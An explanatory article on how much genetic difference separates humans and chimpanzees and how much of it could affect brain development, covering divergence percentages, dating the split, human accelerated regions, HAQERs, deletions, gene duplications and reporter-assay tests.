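# How much genetic information separates human from chimpanzee brains

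## What is being counted?

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans. All three descend from a population of African apes that lived between about five and nine million years ago, and their DNA is still very similar. The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium (2005), in *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome*, compared the human genome with that of Clint, a captive male chimpanzee. In the parts that could be aligned, 1.23% of the letters differed.

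Humans and chimpanzees are much less alike than their DNA. Both use tools and fight in groups, but only humans habitually walk upright and have complex language, and a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. A human child learns to speak within a few years and can go on to learn reading and algebra. Chimpanzees raised by people from infancy learn far less. So a small difference in DNA accompanies a very large difference in what a brain can learn. How puzzling that is depends on how many of the differing letters affect the brain, and on how large an effect a few letters can have.

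### Letters, genes and regulatory DNA

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, abbreviated to the letters A, C, G and T. A genome is one complete set of an organism's DNA. The human genome has about three billion letters, and most cells carry two versions of it, one from each parent. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) reports almost gapless genomes for six ape species and puts the chimpanzee's at 3.14 billion letters.

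A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells copy into a related molecule, RNA. For many genes, the cell uses the RNA copy as a template for a protein, a chain of amino acids, each determined by three letters of the gene. Proteins give a cell its shape, carry signals and speed up chemical reactions. Apes have much the same proteins. Yoo and colleagues counted between 22,114 and 23,735 protein-coding genes, depending on the species, and the typical human protein differs from its chimpanzee counterpart by only two amino acids.

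Only one or two per cent of the genome codes for protein. Part of the remainder is regulatory DNA, which affects when, where and how strongly genes are active. A neuron and a liver cell in the same body have the same genes and differ because different genes are active in them. One important kind of regulatory DNA is the enhancer, a stretch that raises the activity of a gene in particular cells at particular times when certain proteins attach to it. The gene may be far from the enhancer along the DNA. A changed letter in an enhancer can therefore alter how much of a protein the embryonic brain makes, or for how many days, without changing the protein itself. Much of the rest of the genome has no known function, and most changes there probably do nothing.

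### How three billion letters direct the growth of a brain

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If someone has picked a number from 1 to 8 at random, three questions will always find it, because each can halve the possibilities (the first could be "is it above 4?"). The choice therefore amounts to three bits. A DNA letter is one of four possibilities, so it takes two questions, or two bits. Three billion letters can hold at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which *Lost in translation* compares to the capacity of an old compact disc.

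The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Zador (2019) calculated the size of such a list in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*. A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with more than a thousand connections, so it has at least 10<sup>14</sup> connections. Specifying which of the 10<sup>11</sup> neurons a connection targets takes about 37 bits, so the whole list takes 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if every letter were used for wiring. A genome could hold the list for a small enough nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which would take some 60,000 bits to list by the same method, and its wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

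In large brains the genome supplies rules for growing the wiring. In a simple model from *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings*, each cell has a label of five binary digits, and each digit records whether a particular gene is active in that cell. One possible rule is "every cell whose label starts with 101 connects to every cell whose label starts with 110". Four possible labels start with 101 and four with 110, so the rule creates 16 connections. Listing them individually takes 160 bits, because each connection needs five bits for the sending cell and five for the receiving one. Writing the rule takes ten symbols, each of them 0, 1 or "either", which is about 16 bits. The saving grows quickly with the length of the label. With 20 digits, the same rule creates about 17 billion connections and still takes only about 63 bits.

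Real development is messier than this, and it also has to get the connecting fibres to the right place. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that the family tree of dividing cells leaves behind gradients of gene activity, which growing fibres can follow across the brain. A plain list of a mouse brain's connections would take roughly 10 terabytes, but on this account the embryo doesn't need one, because it builds the connections from a much shorter description as the brain grows. Experience supplies the remaining information. Zador gives the example of rat pups, which form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest. The capacity is therefore innate, but what goes on the map depends on where they have been.

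The number of changed DNA letters is a poor guide to the number of changed connections in the brain, because a change to a developmental rule takes effect wherever the rule applies. For example, a very small change in DNA could in principle make the cells that give rise to neurons go through one extra round of division. If each of them divided into two cells of the same kind, the brain would end up with about twice as many neurons.

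### Kinds of difference

The simplest difference between two genomes is a substitution, a single letter replaced by another. In the human lineage, two substitutions changed two amino acids in FOXP2, a protein with a role in speech. An indel is a stretch of DNA, from one letter to many thousands long, that one lineage gained or lost. A duplication is an extra copy of a stretch of DNA, sometimes including a whole gene. Suntsova and Buzdin (2020), in *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*, describe one relevant to the brain. Humans have truncated extra copies of the gene *SRGAP2*, and the protein from one of them interferes with the original protein, which helps shape the contact points between neurons. Whole chromosomes can also be rearranged. Two ancestral chromosomes fused to form human chromosome 2, which is why humans have 46 chromosomes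 and chimpanzees 48.

Because one indel can cover thousands of letters, counting events gives a different result from counting letters. The consortium found about five million indels and 35 million substitutions, but the indels cover more DNA. Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn (2006), in *What makes us human*, add the indels' roughly 90 million letters to the substitutions and get a total divergence of about 4%, which is as correct as the lower figure for substitutions alone.

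The 1.23% also includes some letters that do not separate the species, because individuals within each species differ too. Even the two copies of Clint's genome differed from each other at about a million places. At those places the draft sequence shows one of the two letters, chosen arbitrarily, so a mismatch with the human sequence might have disappeared if the other letter had been used. The differences that matter for comparing species are fixed ones, where all, or nearly all, members of one species carry one version and all members of the other carry another. The consortium estimated that variation within the two species accounts for 14–22% of the mismatches, which leaves a fixed divergence of 1.06% or less. It based this estimate on a model of how far back the copies within each species share ancestors, because nobody then had the genomes of many chimpanzees to compare. In a typical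 stretch of a thousand letters, about 12 differ between one human and one chimpanzee, and about ten of those differences are fixed.

### Which lineage changed?

Suppose humans have an A at some position and chimpanzees have a G. Comparing the two cannot show which species' letter changed. That requires an outgroup, a species whose ancestors branched off earlier, and the gorilla is the obvious choice. If gorillas also have a G, the simplest explanation is that the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had a G and the letter changed on the human lineage, the line of descent from that ancestor to living humans. If gorillas have an A, the change probably happened on the chimpanzee lineage.

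The method gives the wrong answer in a minority of cases. The ancestral populations of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas varied genetically, and the three species inherited that variation differently in different parts of the genome. In some parts, a chimpanzee's DNA is therefore more closely related to a gorilla's than to a human's, which biologists call incomplete lineage sorting. Yoo and colleagues found it, on average, in 39.5% of the ape genome outside the sex chromosomes. There, a G shared by chimpanzee and gorilla may be the newer letter and the human A the original. Checking a more distantly related ape, such as the orangutan, catches many of these errors. A much more distant species can introduce a different error, because it has had time to change at the same position. Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn report that the macaque, a monkey, worked much better than the mouse for sorting human changes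 from chimpanzee ones.

About half of the differences arose on the human lineage, or around five of the ten fixed differences per thousand letters. Published figures sometimes don't separate these from changes on the chimpanzee lineage. Suntsova and Buzdin, for example, call the whole 1.23% human-specific, but that number includes changes on both lineages and variation within each species.

### How long ago, and how many generations?

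Substitutions accumulate at a roughly steady rate, so their number can be used to estimate when the human and chimpanzee copies of a stretch of DNA last shared an ancestor. That ancestor is older than the split between the species, because the two copies had usually already diverged within the ancestral population. The consortium put the split at about 6–7 million years ago and the extra age of the DNA at perhaps one to two million years. *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information* estimates that each lineage has accumulated about 0.00625 substitutions per position since the DNA's common ancestor but only about 0.00473 since the species separated, so roughly a quarter of the divergence is older than the split. Some differences that are now fixed must therefore have begun as variation within the ancestral population. Mutation rates measured in living families give a still older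 age for the DNA, about 12 million years according to *Human Germline Mutation and the Erratic Evolutionary Clock*. But the same rates put the human–orangutan divergence at 31 million years, which is implausibly early, so the 12 million is probably too high as well.

The split itself is commonly dated to six to seven million years ago, and recent estimates fall on both sides of that range. Yoo and colleagues, modelling the complete ape genomes, got 5.5–6.3 million. d’Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues (2026), in *Parting ways*, collected 202 published estimates with a mean of 6.76 million; when they pooled only the genome-wide studies, they got 8.0 million, with a range of about 7.3 to 8.7. They had first dropped every estimate below 4.4 million years as incompatible with accepted fossils, which raises the average somewhat, and the pooled studies share many assumptions, so their agreement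 is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the dispute is over where to place *Sahelanthropus*, a fossil ape from Chad about 7.2 million years old. If it belongs on either the human or the chimpanzee branch, the split must be older than the fossil, and the date from the complete genomes is too young.

Converting the years since the split into generations requires a generation length. Allendorf and Ryman (2026), in *Generation Length*, define this as the average age of parents when their offspring are born, with mothers and fathers counting equally. It is about 27 years for humans (23.2 for mothers, 30.7 for fathers) and 24.6 for chimpanzees. The chimpanzee figure comes from genetic parentage tests by Langergraber and colleagues. It is longer than earlier studies had assumed, which moved the estimated split back to 7–8 million years ago. If the number of mutations per generation is the same,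 longer generations mean fewer mutations per year, so the observed divergence takes more years to build up. *Appropriate Assignment* cites a reconstructed estimate of 26.3 years for the common ancestor's generation length.

| Estimate of the split | Million years ago | Generations at 25 years each |
|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | 5.5–6.3 | 220,000–252,000 |
| Common estimate | 6–7 | 240,000–280,000 |
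| Langergraber, in Allendorf and Ryman | 7–8 | 280,000–320,000 |
| d’Oliveira Coelho and colleagues, genome studies | 7.3–8.7 | 292,000–348,000 |

A reasonable working figure is 250,000 generations since the split, though it may be a little low. Higher figures in the literature often come from assuming shorter generations. *GC-biased gene conversion in X-chromosome palindromes*, for example, assumes 20 years for simplicity and gets 350,000 generations from a split seven million years ago. The uncertainty is less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what the genetic differences do.

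### Four different questions

"How different are humans and chimpanzees genetically?" can mean at least four things: how many DNA letters differ, how many of those differences have any effect on the body, how many affect the brain, and how many natural selection favoured. People often answer one of these questions with a number that belongs to another, usually the 1% figure.

Counting the letters that differ is mostly a technical matter of aligning the sequences and deciding how to treat indels. Establishing what the differences do is much harder. A variant that does nothing can still spread until everyone has it, because some individuals happen to leave more descendants than others. The consortium concluded that this process, called genetic drift, explains most of the differences, with a minority of functionally important changes hidden among them. Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn note that a catalogue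 of human-specific features does not yet describe the genetic basis of human traits.

Many of the functional differences affect the immune system, skin, gut or sperm production. The puzzle concerns only brain-relevant differences, meaning fixed differences on the human lineage that change how the brain develops or works, whether or not selection favoured them.

That last condition is there because drift can fix a variant that alters the brain slightly, even one that is slightly harmful, and selection can strongly favour a variant that doesn't affect the brain. Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn describe a survey of more than 11,000 human and chimpanzee genes that found signs of selection in 304. Genes for immunity, the production of eggs and sperm, cell death and the senses were over-represented among them.

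The usual tests are also much better at finding some kinds of selection than others. One compares the rate of substitutions that change an amino acid with the rate of those that don't. A ratio above one points to selection for change, because in a gene that had stopped mattering the ratio would only drift up towards one. But if selection favoured two or three changes in a gene and removed changes everywhere else, the ratio will usually be well below one and the test will miss them. The test also can't be used on enhancers, because they don't code for amino acids.

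## How many fixed DNA differences are there?

The 2005 draft chimpanzee genome gave the first count that covered most of the genome, about 35 million substitutions and five million indels. The indels cover some 90 million letters, an average of about 18 each. *New Genome Comparison Finds Chimps, Humans Very Similar at the DNA Level* (2005), a press release from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, which supported the work, reports that a human and a chimpanzee differ at about ten times as many places as two humans do. It also reports that a human and a mouse differ at about sixty times as many places as a human and a chimpanzee.

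Suntsova and Buzdin point out that the 2005 chimpanzee sequence contained several thousand gaps, and that researchers had used the human genome as a template in the last stages of assembling it, which made chimpanzee DNA look more like human DNA than it is. The sequencing method also had trouble telling apart nearly identical copies of the same stretch. These problems mattered little for ordinary DNA, but they left much of the repetitive DNA out of the comparison.

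### One insertion, several percentages

Here is an invented stretch of DNA from two people and a chimpanzee. All three have the same 100,000 letters, except for substitutions. Person A also has an extra copy of a LINE-1 element, a piece of DNA about 6,000 letters long that can copy itself into new places in the genome.

```
Person A     ...ACGTTAGC[6,000-letter insertion]CATGGA...
Person B     ...ACGTTAGC------------------------CATGGA...
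Chimpanzee   ...ACGTCAGC------------------------CATGGA...
```

The fifth letter is a substitution because both people have a T and the chimpanzee has a C. Suppose the whole stretch contains 1,200 substitutions between either person and the chimpanzee, and 100 between the two people.

| | A and chimpanzee | B and chimpanzee | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutions, as a share of aligned letters | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
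| Separate events | 1,201 | 1,200 | 101 |
| Differing letters, including the insertion | 7,200 | 1,200 | 6,100 |
| Share of the first genome with no counterpart | 5.7% | 0% | 5.7% |

The insertion is one event, but it adds five times as many differing letters as all the substitutions together. The last row also depends on the direction of the comparison. The share is zero if the chimpanzee's sequence comes first, because every chimpanzee letter has a counterpart in person A. The insertion doesn't separate the species, since person B lacks it, but anyone who compared only person A with the chimpanzee would still count it.

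Long rows of repeats are even harder. If one genome has 300 copies of a unit in a row and another has 200, the sequence often doesn't show which copies correspond, and an alignment program may leave many unmatched. The genes for ribosomal RNA, which cells need for making proteins, sit in rows like this. Yoo and colleagues cite a study of ten human genomes in which the number of copies on chromosome 14 ranged from 22 to 260.

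### The complete ape genomes

Sequencing machines read DNA in fragments, and a computer program fits the fragments together by their overlaps. A fragment that lies entirely inside a repeat could belong in any of several places. Yoo and colleagues addressed this problem by combining two kinds of long fragment. The first kind is very accurate, and it covered each letter about 90 times on average. The second is less accurate, but many of its fragments are longer than 100,000 letters and can span a repeat. The program used the accurate fragments to map the possible paths, then used the longest fragments to choose among them.

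The team then had to separate the two copies of each chromosome, one inherited from the animal's mother and one from its father. For the bonobo and the gorilla, they used the parents' DNA. For the other species, including the chimpanzee, they used a technique called Hi-C, which detects pieces of DNA that lie close together in the cell and so probably belong to the same chromosome.

The 2025 comparison used new genome assemblies in which 215 of the 290 chromosomes are complete from end to end, with less than one error per 2.7 million letters. Most of the remaining gaps are in the rows of ribosomal RNA genes. The new assemblies contain between 286 and 706 million more letters of repeats than earlier ones, depending on the species, so much of the DNA in the 2025 comparison was missing from older comparisons.

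For substitutions, the result barely changed. In Yoo and colleagues' alignments, a human and a chimpanzee differ at 1.3–1.4% of aligned letters on the autosomes, the chromosomes other than X and Y. That is between 34 and 36 million letters, against 35 million in 2005. (The text of their supplementary notes gives 0.15–0.16%, but this must be a misplaced decimal point, because the same notes give 0.16% for two humans.)

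The number that attracted attention is the gap divergence, which Yoo and colleagues define as the share of positions in one genome that are not aligned to the other. They calculated it in segments of a million letters and averaged the results. Insertions, deletions and lost genes all raise it, and they note that missing data and failures of the alignment program do too. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either failed to align or did not fit a simple one-to-one alignment. Comparisons between humans and gorillas span 17.9% to 27.3%, and those between humans and chimpanzees are near the bottom of the full range.

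### Why 1%, 5% and 15% describe the same two genomes

The figure of about 1% counts only substitutions in DNA that aligns. Estimates of 4% or 5% also include DNA that is present in one species and absent in the other, which in 2005 meant the 90 million letters of indels. The complete genomes allow a rough check, because Yoo and colleagues aligned their reference human genome with a second person's as well as a chimpanzee's. With one method, 93.6% of the reference autosomes aligned with the second person's and 89.4% with the chimpanzee's. With another, the figures were 95.1% and 91.1%. The chimpanzee figure is about four percentage points lower in both cases, a difference of some 120 million letters. Adding the 1.3% of substitutions gives a little over 5%, close to the older estimate. The subtraction is crude, because the DNA that fails to align between two people need not be the DNA that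 fails to align between species.

The figure of about 15% comes from adding the substitutions to the whole gap divergence, which includes all the DNA an alignment program can't pair up, even where two people's genomes wouldn't match each other. In the two alignments above, 5–6% of one human genome had no match in another human's.

Gap divergence depends heavily on variation within a species and on the quality of the assembly. When Yoo and colleagues compared the two copies of the genome in a single gorilla, one from each parent, they found a gap divergence of 13.8%, which is above the lower end of the range for comparisons between species. A gap divergence this large therefore doesn't by itself show that two genomes come from different species.

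The 2025 genomes confirm the 1% figure for the DNA it always described, and the 4% figure is also about right for what it included. The 15% figure does not replace the 1% figure, because it includes many things that the 1% figure leaves out, some of which are not differences between the species.

The claim has some basis, though, because the older figures left out DNA that differs between species. Yoo and colleagues looked for structurally divergent regions, which are stretches in one lineage that don't align with the other species at all or are less than 85% identical to them. They found an average of 327 million letters of such DNA per ape lineage, about 10% of the genome. Many of these regions lie in the centromeres, where the cell's machinery takes hold of a chromosome during division, and in blocks of repeats near the chromosome ends. Most chimpanzee chromosomes have these end blocks,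 but no human chromosomes do. Differences are spread unevenly across the genome. Depending on the alignment, 92–95% of the human X chromosome matches the chimpanzee's, but only 20–34% of the Y does.

Most of this newly visible DNA is repetitive, and there is little reason to expect it to affect the brain in proportion to its length. But the structurally divergent regions also include gene-rich duplications, and some of the human-specific gene copies are candidates for a role in brain development.

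### Duplications and rearrangements

In a study reviewed by Suntsova and Buzdin, researchers compared ape genomes assembled without using the human genome as a template. They found 17,789 fixed structural variants specific to humans, 11,897 of them insertions and 5,892 deletions. Only 46 of the deletions looked likely to disrupt a gene.

Mobile elements account for many of the insertions. Humans have about 5,000 copies of a short element called *Alu* at places in the genome where chimpanzees have none, and chimpanzees have about 1,500 where humans have none. LINE-1 elements have added about 2,000 new copies in each lineage. Because *Alu* copies are so similar, two of them can recombine, which deletes the DNA between them. At least 492 deletions on the human lineage happened this way, but together they removed only about 400,000 letters.

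Estimates of how many genes were duplicated or lost depend heavily on the method. Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn cite an early survey that found 134 genes with more copies in humans than in other apes and only six with fewer. Its probes came from human genes, so it could hardly detect genes that humans had lost. Using complete sequences, Yoo and colleagues counted slightly more than 1,000 genes gained, duplicated or lost in each ape relative to humans. Out of 19,244 primate genes, they found only six that were largely restricted to humans, and one of those also occurs in gorillas.

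An inversion is a stretch of DNA that has been cut out and put back in reverse, which changes the order of the DNA but leaves nearly all of its letters as they were. Nine inversions between human and chimpanzee chromosomes are large enough to see under a microscope. Two arose on the human lineage and seven on the chimpanzee's. Yoo and colleagues found 1,140 inversions longer than 10,000 letters among all the species they compared. About half were in both copies of an ape's genome, and the rest were in only one copy and probably vary within the species. The human lineage had about a fifth of the number expected from its length. Inversions add almost nothing to any of the percentages, even when they cover millions of letters.

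### Proteins

In 2005, NHGRI reported that 29% of proteins are identical in humans and chimpanzees, and that the typical human protein has changed just once since the two species split. The typical chimpanzee protein has also changed once, which gives the two differences per protein that most accounts cite.

A newer comparison, *Apparent differences between human and chimp proteomes are reduced*, gives a larger number. It covers 16,711 pairs of matching proteins and lists 122,490 positions where the two species have different amino acids. Removing the positions where some people have the chimpanzee's amino acid leaves 100,639, or about six per protein. Part of the gap between two and six may arise because two describes a typical protein, while six is an average, which a few fast-changing proteins can raise a great deal. Errors in the sequences may also contribute. Another 287,482 positions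 exist in only one species' version of the protein, many of them perhaps because the databases list different versions of the same gene's product.

de Freitas, Gonçalves and Gralle (2016), in *Functional test of PCDHB11, the most human-specific neuronal surface protein*, used a stricter rule. They started from a list of positions where 100 copies of the human genome all agreed and differed from the chimpanzee, the orangutan and the macaque. Almost half of human proteins had at least one such position. Among 329 proteins on the surface of brain cells, 136 did, and the most changed of them had 12.

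These results imply roughly 10,000 to 50,000 amino-acid changes on the human lineage. The lower figure assumes one change in each of half the roughly 20,000 proteins, and the upper figure is half of the 100,639. Even at the upper figure, fewer than one in 300 substitutions on the human lineage changed a protein.

### The total for the human lineage

About half of the 35 million substitutions, or roughly 17 million, occurred on the human lineage. Most of these are outside protein-coding DNA, as *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* notes. Yoo and colleagues made a quick family tree from the complete genomes to guide their alignment. It supports an even split, with about 0.0065 substitutions per letter on the human branch and 0.0063–0.0066 on the branches leading to chimpanzees and bonobos.

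Counts of individual positions can be split less evenly between the two lineages. *Complex genetic architecture underlies human hand and foot evolution* studied regulatory DNA that is active in the developing skeleton of the hands and feet. It counted every position where the human letter differed from both the chimpanzee's and the gorilla's, after removing positions that vary among people. It found 2.46 million substitutions on the human lineage and 2.01 million on the chimpanzee lineage. The two lineages have had the same time to change, so some of this imbalance may come from the method. Even at face value, these counts place only 55% of the differences on the human lineage.

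Subtracting the 14–22% that the consortium judged not to be fixed leaves about 14 or 15 million fixed substitutions. More complete human genomes should make that correction more reliable. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* searches for rapidly changed regions, using eight complete copies of the human genome to separate differences between species from differences among people. If indels also divide about equally between the two lineages, the human lineage has roughly 2.5 million, including those that are not fixed.

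Which of these counts to use depends on the question:

| Question | Suitable count | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| How long ago did the two species' DNA share an ancestor? | Substitutions as a share of aligned letters | 1.2–1.4% |
| How much DNA does one species have that the other lacks? | Letters in indels and structurally divergent regions | 90 million in 2005, more in complete genomes |
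| How much of one genome can a program pair with the other? | Gap divergence | 12.5% or more unpaired |
| How many proteins changed on the human lineage? | Proteins with a fixed human-specific amino acid | Almost half |
| How many mutations separate humans from the common ancestor? | Events on the human lineage | 17 million substitutions and 2.5 million indels |

For the evolution of the brain, it is best to start by counting mutation events. An insertion of 6,000 letters arises in one individual as a single mutation, and drift or selection spreads it as a unit as long as it stays in one piece. Counting its letters would treat it as 6,000 separate steps.

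## How many of them could affect the brain?

The human lineage has about 14 or 15 million fixed substitutions and up to 2.5 million fixed indels. Franchini and Pollard (2015), in *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, expect many of these changes to have little or no effect. Even a change in useful DNA may do little, because biological networks often have enough redundancy to compensate for it. Nobody can test millions of changes one at a time in a growing human brain, so biologists use filters that keep only changes with a property that brain-relevant differences are likely to share. Any such filter inevitably discards some changes that matter.

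### How much of the genome does anything useful?

The broadest filter keeps only changes in functional DNA, and how much it removes depends on what "functional" means. ENCODE, a large project that mapped biochemical activity in human cells, concluded that 80.4% of the genome is functional. Schrider and Kern (2015, *Inferring selective constraint from population genomic data suggests recent regulatory turnover in the human brain*) reject defining function by biochemical activity, because DNA can be active without affecting the organism. They call DNA functional only if damaging it harms survival or reproduction. Selection tends to remove mutations from such DNA, so it changes more slowly than the rest. Comparisons between mammals put the share of slowly changing, or conserved, DNA at about 5%.

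If fixed substitutions were spread evenly, about 700,000 would lie in that 5%. The real number is probably lower, because conserved DNA changes slowly by definition. In some of the most conserved stretches, the chimpanzee lineage has had about 0.2 changes per 100 letters, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 in ordinary DNA. At the lower rate, 5% of the genome would contain about 300,000 human-lineage changes. So the range is roughly 300,000 to 700,000. Many of those changes probably survived because they did no harm.

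This filter excludes any DNA that became useful only on the human lineage. Schrider and Kern looked for such DNA in the variation among 1,064 living people. Where a stretch of DNA matters today, harmful variants stay rare, and the DNA around them varies less too. They trained a program to recognise this pattern in windows of 10,000 letters, then compared the results with conservation across species. A window that shows the pattern in people but is not conserved in other mammals has probably gained a function. Such gains were unusually common near genes for neurotransmitter receptors, the proteins neurons use to detect chemical signals. The windows are far too long to show which letters are responsible.

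### Human accelerated regions

A human accelerated region, or HAR, is a sequence that stayed nearly unchanged across mammals or vertebrates and then changed quickly on the human lineage. To find HARs, researchers align the genomes of many species, identify the stretches that hardly vary, and test whether the human version has more changes than the usual slow rate predicts. They reason that long conservation shows the sequence has a function, and that a burst of change suggests the function may have changed.

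The average HAR is 266 letters long, according to *The role of contactin-associated protein-like 2 in neurodevelopmental disease and human cerebral cortex evolution*. It has about 1.7 human-specific changes per 100 letters, while the chimpanzee version has about 0.2. At these rates, a HAR of average length would have four or five changes in humans and an average of about half a change in chimpanzees. If changes fell at random at the chimpanzee rate, about one stretch of this length in 4,000 would have five or more. A genome-wide search tests many conserved stretches, so it needs a strict threshold, and even then a few regions may be included by chance.

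Published counts of human accelerated regions have grown slightly over time, from nearly 2,700 in Franchini and Pollard (2015) to about 3,000 in *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*, which reports that 96% lie outside protein-coding DNA. Together they cover about 0.025% of the genome and contain some 12,000 or 13,000 human changes, fewer than one in a thousand of the fixed substitutions.

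Many HARs seem to be enhancers in the brain. Cells pack most of their DNA tightly but leave regulatory DNA more open while they are using it, and the proteins around active enhancers carry characteristic chemical marks. *Machine learning dissection of Human Accelerated Regions in primate neurodevelopment* (Whalen, Inoue and colleagues, 2023) compared 2,645 HARs with 273 datasets on open DNA and these marks. By a generous standard, which counted open DNA or an active mark at any age and in any region of the human brain, about 70% of the HARs qualified. Only 35% did in other tissues, even though the number of datasets for brain and other tissues was similar. Franchini and Pollard describe a much smaller comparison, which used a few datasets from embryonic brain tissue and neural cells and found only 106 HARs with marks of enhancer activity.

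A HAR can also change quickly without gaining a new function. When chromosomes exchange pieces during the formation of eggs and sperm, the cell repairs mismatched letters with a slight preference for G and C. This process, GC-biased gene conversion, can spread a G or a C through a population even if the change brings no benefit. Whalen and colleagues estimate that about 20% of HARs fit this pattern. Loss of function is a less likely explanation for most of the others, because a sequence that no longer mattered would change at close to the ordinary rate, and the average HAR has changed more than twice as fast.

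Requiring deep conservation also leaves out enhancers that arose more recently, in apes or monkeys. *Human evolution* describes a search that required conservation only among primates and looked at DNA that is open in at least one of 130 cell types. The search found 524 accelerated regions, many of which stricter searches had missed.

### HAQERs

Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans*, drop the requirement of conservation. Their human ancestor quickly evolved regions, or HAQERs, are among the stretches that changed fastest on the human lineage. Their program slides a window of 500 letters along an alignment of complete ape genomes and counts the changes in each window between the reconstructed human–chimpanzee ancestor and a reconstructed ancestor of the sampled humans. An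 indel counts as one change whatever its length. A HAQER has at least 29 changes per 500 letters, compared with an average of about three on the human lineage.

The threshold is so high because the mutation rate varies along the chromosomes. Luo and colleagues based it on the fastest-changing stretch of ten million letters in the genome, instead of the average, so that a region wouldn't qualify just because the DNA around it changes quickly. They found 1,596 HAQERs, which cover about 1.7 million letters, or 0.05% of the genome. An earlier search that used a single complete human genome had found 3,268. Much of the excess came from counting variants carried by that one person as differences between species.

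Every HAQER has at least 29 changes, so together they contain at least 46,000. If the threshold density holds across all 1.7 million letters, the total is closer to 100,000. Most of these changes may have no effect individually. The same method finds 2,517 such regions on the chimpanzee lineage and 2,403 on the bonobo's, so humans are not unusual in having many fast-changed regions.

HAQERs mutate unusually fast, which explains part of the divergence. Using estimates of local mutation rates, Luo and colleagues found that HAQERs mutate much faster than ordinary DNA, whereas HARs do not differ from the background. But a high mutation rate should raise both the number of variants among living people and the number of fixed differences, and HAQERs have more fixed differences than expected from the number of variants. This excess would be expected if selection had helped some changes to spread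 long ago. It persists when repetitive DNA, where variants are hard to detect, is left out.

This evidence is about HAQERs as a group, and Luo and colleagues expect that mutation and chance account for some individual ones. In addition, 5.5% of all HAQERs overlap regions where GC-biased gene conversion has probably acted. The human sample also had no complete genomes from Africa, so a few of the changes may not be shared by all humans.

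The link to the brain is weaker than for HARs. Only 125 HAQERs overlap enhancers that cells keep silenced but ready for use, and 70 overlap promoters, the starting points of genes, in the same state. HAQERs overlap active enhancers less often than expected by chance. Luo and colleagues put seven HAQERs whose DNA is open in the developing brain into the brains of mouse embryos, and all seven raised the activity of a test gene. The experiment shows that some HAQERs are brain enhancers, but it compared them with scrambled sequences rather than the chimpanzee versions, so it doesn't show whether the human changes made them more or less active.

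Searches for dense clusters of change all miss isolated changes, even those with large effects. If a single substitution doubled an enhancer's activity and the rest of the enhancer stayed the same, the region would be neither a HAR nor a HAQER. The two amino-acid changes in FOXP2 are far too few to meet the threshold of 29. Lists of accelerated regions are therefore good places to look for brain-relevant differences, but they don't set an upper limit on how many there are.

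### Deletions and duplicated genes

Some conserved sequences are missing from the human genome. The best-known list, published by McLean and colleagues in 2011, has 583 sequences that chimpanzees have and humans lack, mostly outside genes. *Motifome comparison between modern human, Neanderthal and Denisovan* reports that individual sequencing reads confirmed 510 of these, with a median length of 2,804 letters. Each deletion was a single event that may have removed an entire enhancer.

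Much shorter deletions are more common. In 2023 Xue and colleagues listed about 10,000 human-specific deletions in conserved DNA, averaging under three letters. Easterlin and Ahituv (2025), in *Lineage-specific regulatory evolution*, report that 800 of them altered regulatory activity when Xue's group tested them in six kinds of human cell. Of those 800, 42% raised activity, probably in many cases by removing a site where a protein had repressed a gene.

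Larger deletions seem less likely to affect gene activity so far, though the test was narrower. *Mapping cis- and trans-regulatory target genes of human-specific deletions* covers 6,358 human-specific deletions of at least 50 letters. The researchers silenced this DNA in chimpanzee stem cells, which still have it, and screened for effects on growth. They then measured gene activity for selected deletions and found 20 sequences that control it. Two of the 20 are active specifically in the brain. Because the screen used stem cells, it would miss an enhancer that works only in the developing cortex.

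Duplicated genes number in the hundreds. In *Genes with human-specific features are primarily involved with brain, immune and metabolic evolution*, Bitar, Kuiper and colleagues (2019) compiled 856 genes with human-specific features, most often extra copies, from 54 articles. Of these, 588 code for proteins and 186 are pseudogenes, which are broken or inactive copies. Genes with functions in the nervous system were over-represented, but this may partly reflect what researchers chose to study. Bitar and colleagues also found that 61 of the 856 genes were among the most active in at least one of four cell types from the developing human brain.

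A literature survey inherits the gaps in the genomes it relies on, and older genomes got nearly identical gene copies wrong. Soto and colleagues revisited the question in 2025 with a complete human genome and identified 213 gene families with human-specific duplications. In these families, 362 gene copies were present in everyone they tested and active in the brain. Activity in the brain is a weak criterion, because a large share of all genes meet it. But a new gene copy can change a protein's amount or form in one step, so a few hundred duplications may matter more than the same number of substitutions.

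### Testing thousands of sequences at once

A list of candidate regions doesn't show that human and chimpanzee versions behave differently. The main tool for finding out is the massively parallel reporter assay, which measures the effect of thousands of DNA sequences on gene activity in one experiment. It works as follows:

1. Researchers synthesise the human and chimpanzee versions of each candidate, usually about 200 letters long.
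2. They attach each version to a simple test gene and to a barcode, a short sequence that identifies it.
3. They put the whole collection into cells, often with a virus that inserts it into the cells' own DNA.
4. They count how many DNA copies of each barcode the cells contain and how many RNA copies the cells have made.

A sequence that acts as an enhancer increases the amount of RNA made per DNA copy. If the cells hold 100 copies of each version and make 300 RNA copies from the human one and 150 from the chimpanzee one, the human version is twice as active.

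Whalen and colleagues tested the human and chimpanzee versions of 714 HARs in neural progenitors, the cells that give rise to neurons. They counted a HAR as active if either version was more active than the median of a set of known enhancers in at least half of the measurements. They found 293 active HARs, and in 159 of those the two versions differed in activity. The chimpanzee version was stronger in 89 and the human version in 70, so human changes weakened these enhancers slightly more often than they strengthened them.

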